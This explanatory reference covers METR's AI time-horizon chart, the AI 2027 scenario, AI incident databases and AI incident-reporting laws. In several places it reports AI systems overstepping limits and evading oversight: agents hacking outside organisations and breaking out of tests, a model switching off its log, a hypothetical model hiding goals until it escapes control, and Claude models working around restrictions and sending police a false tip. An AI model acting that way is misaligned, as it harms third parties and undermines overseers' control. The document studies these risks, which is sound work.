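4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a task takes people.
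5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

One way to write the curve is:

*P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)*

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is only one hour.

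In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that a four-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labor a model can replace, not how long it can work alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it is not even on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

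The people whom METR times are also new to each project, so a four-hour task is closer to four hours of work by a new contractor than by an employee who already knows the code. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

### How long the horizon is, and how fast it grows

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, reached one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached five hours and 20 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

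The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the scale. When METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake in early 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. In May it added a preview version of a more capable model, Claude Mythos, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

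METR has since widened its tests to include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on skills that could speed up AI research and development (R&D). METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

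In the January estimates, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. Since 2023 it had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. A model with a 16-hour horizon would need log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings to reach 160 hours, which is four weeks of full-time work. The table shows how long that would take, and how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year:

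| Assumption | From 16 to 160 hours | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every 7 months | 23 months | 49 months |
| The horizon doubles every 4.3 months | 14 months | 30 months |
| One doubling takes 4.3 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last | 13 months | 22 months |

Given the confidence interval for the 4.3-month doubling time, the 14 months could be anywhere from 12 to 18. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, or about 5.4 months.

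Outsiders have found the growth rate of METR's time horizons more dependable than any single estimate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's timings were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

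Some doublings can be harder than others even when the growth rate is steady. The statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. So raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from the scale used to measure it. The rise from one hour to more than five hours during 2025 came after the easier range.

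### Whether test results carry over to real work

METR concentrates on software partly because the dangers that most concern it, such as AI systems automating AI research, depend on software skills. Rein also said that software is easier to score automatically than, say, fiction. But work that a computer can score tends to be tidier than most people's jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's original 2025 paper should instead have led with the finding that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the paper's longer tasks. Those models are now old, but newer ones still do worse on messy work than on tidy work. In one of METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

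In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar case with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He looked at the length of task that models completed with 80% reliability in the companies' own work. For the same models, METR's chart would imply a length 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had to estimate the METR figures from a general index of AI capabilities, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. He also considers the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

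For anyone extrapolating the trend, the growth rate on messy work matters more than the current gap. If real-world horizons are 33 times shorter but double every 4.3 months, they lag by about five doublings, or less than two years. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, though the data cover only four months at one company.

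Many readers never see these disputes. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that METR's software tasks could be very valuable. He aimed much of his criticism at social media posts that presented a result about software as if it applied to tasks in general.

### Who has used the chart

A new measurement clearly changed Cotra's mind. In mid-January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later, she decided that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. Cotra now works at METR, so she is not a typical reader, and she changed only a forecast.

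Investors have used the chart to argue for spending more on AI. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of AI systems on long tasks. They extended the seven-month trend to predict that AI systems would reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. The chart helped them make their case to founders and other investors, but their essay doesn't show that it led Sequoia, already a large investor in AI, to fund a company it would otherwise have turned down.

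People have drawn different conclusions from the same trend line. In The Atlantic, Rogé Karma treated it as evidence that the AI boom was not a bubble. Kevin Roose of The New York Times noted that optimists cite the chart to argue that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety cite it as a sign of approaching disaster. A rising line draws attention to AI progress, but readers must judge for themselves whether that progress is dangerous.

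METR's work also appears in company safety documents, though the chart is not always the most important part. Anthropic included a METR assessment in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report released with the model. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than an earlier one, Claude Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a test that involved training a small language model and on information from Anthropic.

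Signs that governments, international bodies and their advisers have seen the chart are easier to find than signs that it changed a policy. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI gives a doubling time of four to seven months. The two ends of that range match METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2019, so METR is the likely source, though a citation would be stronger evidence. Even a citation would show only that the panel thought the trend worth reporting to governments.

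### How AI 2027 turned a trend into a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI systems overtake the best human programmers, and the company runs huge numbers of copies of them to speed up its own research. By the autumn they have produced a successor that is better at AI research than any person and that secretly has goals of its own. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can monitor, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

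AI 2027 dates its events in stages. It first extends METR's trend to estimate when an AI system could outperform the best programmers, assuming that each doubling takes less time than the one before, as in the last row of the table above. On that assumption, by early 2027 AI systems would complete software tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability. AI 2027 then estimates how much a system that outperforms the best programmers would speed up AI research, and uses the faster pace to date the next, more capable system. Because each date depends on the earlier ones, a delay at the first stage pushes back all the later ones.

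Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction, which is right in the sense that a story with many dated steps is much less likely to come true than any one of its steps. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Readers may not allow for this if, as Tversky and Kahneman suggested, one compelling story is enough to make an unprecedented event seem probable. But the detail also lets readers check the reasoning behind it and compare each month's predictions with the news, which they cannot do with an estimate such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

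In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read AI 2027, the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The same fear of falling behind China drives OpenBrain to disaster in AI 2027, but Vance may have had it before he read the paper. Either way, the interview is evidence of the scenario's salience at the top of the government, not of its uptake.

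### What moving the date does to credibility

The authors have moved their forecast dates both later and earlier. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his usual answer had become "around 2030". In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, events that the scenario places two years ahead would take about three. By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The term refers to a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

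Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) returned to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive that year unless companies deliberately slowed down. The largest single reason for the change was a separate METR report on Anthropic, not the time-horizon chart. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

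If someone remembers only the title of AI 2027, a change in the forecast from 2027 to about 2030 looks like a failed prediction, and a change back looks like indecision. Kokotajlo replied that the authors' median estimate was already later than 2027 when they published, and that they had written about a year they considered especially likely. This is a fair defense of the forecast but a weaker defense of the title, because most people who hear of the scenario will never see the probability distribution behind it.

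Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes, so the revisions alone don't discredit Lifland and colleagues. Their model's performance is a better reason for doubt. In August, even its most aggressive version assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied for November. They acknowledge this openly but could not settle on an explanation. That is reason to be wary of the new date as well, although the model had underestimated the pace of progress.

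Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence behind the new date. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's conclusion and says it barely surprised him, but notes that Anthropic redacted most of the information METR relied on. Naam also objects to the redactions and thinks the data from OpenAI and Google point to slower progress, though he acknowledges that Anthropic may be far ahead of both.

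### Whether publicizing progress speeds it up

Some people in AI safety argue that METR's chart has made the danger worse. They say it persuades investors that AI is improving predictably, and that the investors' money then buys computing power and staff, which speeds up progress and leaves less time to make AI safe. Investors and AI companies can profit from the information immediately, while members of the public can do little with it and bear much of the risk.

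Moore's law is a precedent for a trend chart influencing the industry it describes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers came to treat the trend as a schedule. Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, said in 1992 that it was "really a thing about human activity". Moore said in 2000 that companies knew they would fall behind if they moved more slowly than the curve, so they all invested enough to keep up.

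If METR's chart had a similar effect, growth should have sped up after METR published it in March 2025, and the measurements are compatible with that. The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month before the chart, and about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But reinforcement learning could also explain faster progress in 2025. Companies had begun using this method, which rewards a model for correct answers and works especially well in coding and mathematics, before the chart appeared. The confidence intervals are also wide, so the timing can't show whether the chart contributed.

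Defenders of the chart reply that the trend began in 2019, so the chart can't have caused most of it. That is true, but the chart could still affect the trend from now on. They also argue that AI progress follows scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it, which hold whatever anyone believes. But how much computing power a company can buy depends on what its investors believe, so this reply doesn't address the main step of the argument.

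A better reply is that the companies would know how fast they were progressing even if METR published nothing. OpenAI and Google measure how their models perform on internal work, and Anthropic tracks how much of its research AI does. They could still show investors their own figures, but governments and outside researchers would have less to check them against. How much this counts in the chart's favor depends on whether governments use it to prepare, and so far there is better evidence that investors are enthusiastic than that governments are preparing.

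Critics of the chart want METR to keep testing models but to put more effort into tests whose results imply what a developer should do next, such as tests of whether people can monitor what an AI system is doing. A developer whose model does badly on such a test has a specific fault to fix, while a longer time horizon may only help the company raise money.

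## What can records of past AI incidents show about future dangers?

METR's chart shows what AI systems can do in tests, while incident records describe what has gone wrong when people used AI. These records might show which dangers are growing and give early warning of larger ones. The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), MIT's AI Incident Tracker, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

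### How events get into the collections

| Collection | What it admits | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system | Contributors submit mostly news articles, and human editors sort them into incidents |
| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden public events, such as a disruption or crisis, that cause harm or could cause it | Members of the public can submit reports |
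| OECD monitor | Incidents, which led to harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident | Software gathers news articles, and AI models sort them |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | AI models label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity |

Different definitions of an AI incident produce different records, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. If a self-driving car stops just short of a pedestrian, the AI Incident Database can list it as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it is at most a hazard.

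In September 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1,697. By spring 2026, only 123 named contributors had made 84% of the database's submissions (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Most of them submit articles they happen to come across, though some also search for incidents.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 17,000 entries by mid-September, roughly ten times as many. In the spring, more than a third of its entries were hazards, some of which describe warnings rather than events. Recent examples include a speech by the head of an Australian bank about job losses and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. The total therefore partly measures how much people talk about AI's dangers rather than how great those dangers are.

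The monitor also counts some events more than once, because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

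Experts often disagree about how to classify an incident, so the AI Incident Database offers several sets of labels. One set, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones. Only 214 incidents had these labels when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The MIT tracker uses AI models to label about 1,600 incidents, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates each for 13 types of harm on a five-level scale.

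MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of these labels. Two experts independently classified ten incidents and then settled their differences, and researchers compared eight AI models' answers with the agreed ones. On severity, several models matched the agreed answers at least as well as the experts had first matched each other. But the experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts might therefore disagree about which incidents a chart should count as "severe".

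### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of reports depends on more than how dangerous AI is:

*reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported*

Suppose that reports of one kind of AI incident double in a year, while use of the technology triples and publicity raises the share of incidents that people report from 10% to 15%.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
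| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 15% |
| Incidents | 1,000 | about 1,333 |
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 1,000 | about 444 |

Reports have doubled to 200, but incidents have risen by only a third, and the rate per use has fallen by more than half. If the share of incidents reported had instead dropped to 5%, 200 reports would mean 4,000 incidents, and the rate per use would have risen by a third. A reader who sees only the number of reports can't tell these cases apart. The falling rate in the first case may not reassure a regulator, because a third more people have been harmed.

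The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), an editor of the database, warns against treating clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. While adding reports of fake videos from Kosovo's election, he searched local news for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, so his search accounts for a good part of the increase.

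Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If each filter let through 70% of the incidents that reached it, only about 12% would enter the database. Some incidents are also more likely to be missed than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can spread online within hours, but if a credit-scoring system wrongly penalizes people in some neighborhoods of a country where few speak English, the victims may never learn that AI was involved.

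People also find more incidents when they have a reason to look. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security test. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that other developers then quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden jump, even if the incidents had been happening for months.

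### Methods from public health

Health agencies have a similar problem with infectious diseases. They know how many people tested positive, but not how many caught the disease, and more testing finds more cases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt these agencies' methods to AI. They correct incident counts for reporting delays, growth in use and media attention, then try to place each type of incident in one of six phases:

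1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but safeguards reduce their rate and severity.
6. Rare and mitigated: safeguards keep incidents infrequent and mild.

Abraham and colleagues stress that the first phase means only that evidence is lacking. An unprecedented danger would stay in that phase until it happened, however close it was.

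Abraham and colleagues checked the approach using data on self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year, so the state's data include both a fairly complete count and a measure of use. The researchers compared these collisions with the AI Incident Database's entries on automated driving from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had no more than four incidents in any month, while the state had as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. When the researchers assigned phases from each source separately, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

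Some of this mismatch is expected, because the database includes incidents that happened outside California or involved Teslas under human supervision, and newspapers rarely cover a scraped bumper. But if news-based records track car crashes this poorly, they are unlikely to do better with harms that are harder to see.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one source of evidence. To show how, they used the database's reports to identify turning points in California, such as the expansion of the company Cruise in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the state's data. This is weak evidence for the method because the researchers already knew the industry's history, and no independent panel repeated the exercise.

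They also studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated use from the popularity of eight software tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After they adjusted for use and public attention, the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Their statistical rules labeled the later period "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced the risk. The change may well be right, but the result depends heavily on judgment.

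Such labels can attract attention quickly. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog said deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a study had found deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale". The database takes most of its material from the news, so the newspaper was partly reporting a summary of earlier journalism as new research.

Mengesha and colleagues try to answer a simpler question: between two periods, did harm grow faster or slower than people's exposure to it? They define exactly who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately and use the trends to classify the problem:

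| | Exposure is rising | Exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too poor to establish either trend, they call the problem unclassifiable.

Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to estimates of all American chatbot users and arrived at about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations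 that went badly grew by a factor of about 1.7, but the total tripled, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%.

They classify the problem as "mitigating", although the number of bad conversations rose by 1.6 million. When they allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, "mitigating" received a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. Even these weights may be too confident, because the calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots, including companion chatbots popular with teenagers, behave like OpenAI's. OpenAI's tests also used especially challenging conversations, so the estimates may overstate how often ordinary ones went badly.

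The incident databases added little to these estimates beyond a minimum number of cases and some detail about them. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce what they are doing and failed attacks usually go unreported. They also state that their framework will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm.

### When small events warn of large ones

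Aviation is the standard example of an industry that learns about disasters from smaller events. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early because its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. It hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning.

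The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details, looks for hazards and alerts people who can fix them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, so pilots have a reason to describe mistakes nobody else saw.

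Near misses are useful because they are much more common than crashes but can have the same causes. They can also help estimate the risk:

*crashes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a crash*

If an airline industry has 1,000 near misses of one kind each year, and one in 10,000 such events ends in a crash, it should expect a crash about every ten years. If near misses double and nothing else changes, it should expect one about every five years. If near misses became more serious, that would also be a warning, because the chance of a crash might be rising.

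This reasoning fails when small and large accidents have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its improving record on personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters. But preventing slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a drop in false citations in AI-written legal briefs would be weak evidence about whether an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon.

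Some AI incidents resemble aviation's near misses. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had made crude attempts to hack Canada's national library and archives on May 28 and June 9, 2026. The attempts apparently failed. Transluce reported them to the Canadian government on September 28, according to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. An agent with better hacking skills might have succeeded, so the attempts are evidence of a larger danger. But the warning came from outsiders more than three months after the second attempt, and Transluce could not confidently say whose agents were responsible. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

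Someone also has to notice a near miss. A pilot who narrowly misses a mountain may realize it, but an AI system's mistake can look like a normal result. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. These were service failures, such as outages, slow responses and poor answers, rather than harms to people. Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest.

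Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the number of AI services still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of software. A monitor can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but may miss a fluent answer that is wrong. Monitors for AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other services. AI companies have since added AI models that check other models' inputs and outputs, so these figures may have changed. The figures also exclude any incident that neither a person nor a monitor noticed.

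Some dangers may cause no minor incidents before a serious one. Suppose an AI system has goals that its developers don't know about, and behaves well as long as they can shut it down. It would produce no near misses before its first serious attempt to escape their control, which might succeed. Correcting every bad behavior that developers see could even make the record more misleading, because the number of incidents will fall while the bad behaviors that remain will tend to be the ones they can't see.

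Other dangers produce minor incidents that the public rarely hears about. When a chatbot refuses to help someone with a biological weapon, that is a kind of near miss, but usually only the company can see it. The public record also contains little from developers' own tests. In an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, only 2% of incidents happened before the AI system's release. About half of the incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to MIT, so the record is much better evidence about deepfakes than about AI systems that escape control.

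Companies' internal records may contain much more. In September 2026, Axios reported tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, as Marcus (2026) relates in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. Most caused no known harm, so many could be useful as near misses if outsiders could study them. The total alone would not show whether agents were becoming more dangerous, because companies were also using far more of them.

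## Which AI incidents must be reported to governments, and what happens to the reports?

AI companies know about many incidents that never reach a public database, so a law requiring companies to report them could alert governments to dangers that journalists can't see. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027.

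These laws cover little of what has gone wrong so far. In 2026, AI agents broke out of several tests and hacked outside organizations, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that none of these breakouts has clearly met the American states' definition of a reportable incident.

### Who has to report, and how quickly

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act places one reporting duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) and another on providers of "high-risk" systems (Article 73), which are AI systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring.

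| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
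| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Planned for August 2026, possibly later |

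SB 53 and Article 55 therefore apply today, and the New York and Illinois laws do not. The European Commission planned for Article 73 to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

The AI Act does not define "undue delay" for general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply, sets deadlines for a first report. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

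The possible fines differ much more than the deadlines. California can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is more. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's limit would be $600 million. A fine of any size deters a company from leaving an incident unreported only if the company thinks someone might discover it.

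### Harm that has happened and danger that has grown

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes at least one of these harms:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four describe harm that has already happened. SB 53 also starts from harm, but goes further in one case. Its definition of a critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues set beside the EU's, covers four kinds of event:

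- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

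Only the deception trigger can apply when nobody has been hurt. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so that a company can look for the behavior without having to report every instance it finds. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

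The invented model at the start of this reference switched off its log. This hurt nobody, so the AI Act would not require a report. In California, whether the company had to report it would depend on why the model did it and how much the behavior raised the risk of a disaster. The company makes that judgment first, and it may prefer to conclude that no report is needed.

A trigger based on harm produces fewer false alarms and is easier to apply, since a company usually knows whether someone has died. But it can't give early warning of a danger whose first serious case is a catastrophe. California's deception trigger could give such a warning, although its wording leaves so much to judgment that companies may file few reports.

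An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition instead, so a large developer can use the same test in both states, though its deadlines will differ.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules deal well with small events that form a pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. They also found no duty to report near misses and no way to escalate an incident because its harm would be irreversible.

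### The false tip to Philadelphia police

A 2026 case shows how much these definitions leave out. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its browsing tool.

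In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it landed on a page about an unsolved murder and sent Philadelphia police a tip through the site's form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

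The tip did no known damage. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and then found it marked as spam in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It had never reached investigators.

| Rule | Did Anthropic have to report the tip? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not. The tip injured nobody, and the model deceived the police, not Anthropic. |
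| RAISE Act and SB 315 | No, because neither law had taken effect. The same event in 2027 would probably not qualify either. |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not, because the tip caused none of the harms on the EU's list. |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No. A general-purpose model browsing random pages in a test is not a high-risk system. |

Outsiders also can't confirm that Haiku 4.5 counts as a frontier model under SB 53. It is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the company does not publish how much computing power went into training it.

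Under the AI Act, someone could argue that a false tip threatens fundamental rights because police might investigate an innocent person. That argument would be much stronger if officers had acted on the tip, or if the case had been in Europe. In its defense, the company could cite the act's exemption for research and testing, but this covers work on a model before it goes on the market, and Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025.

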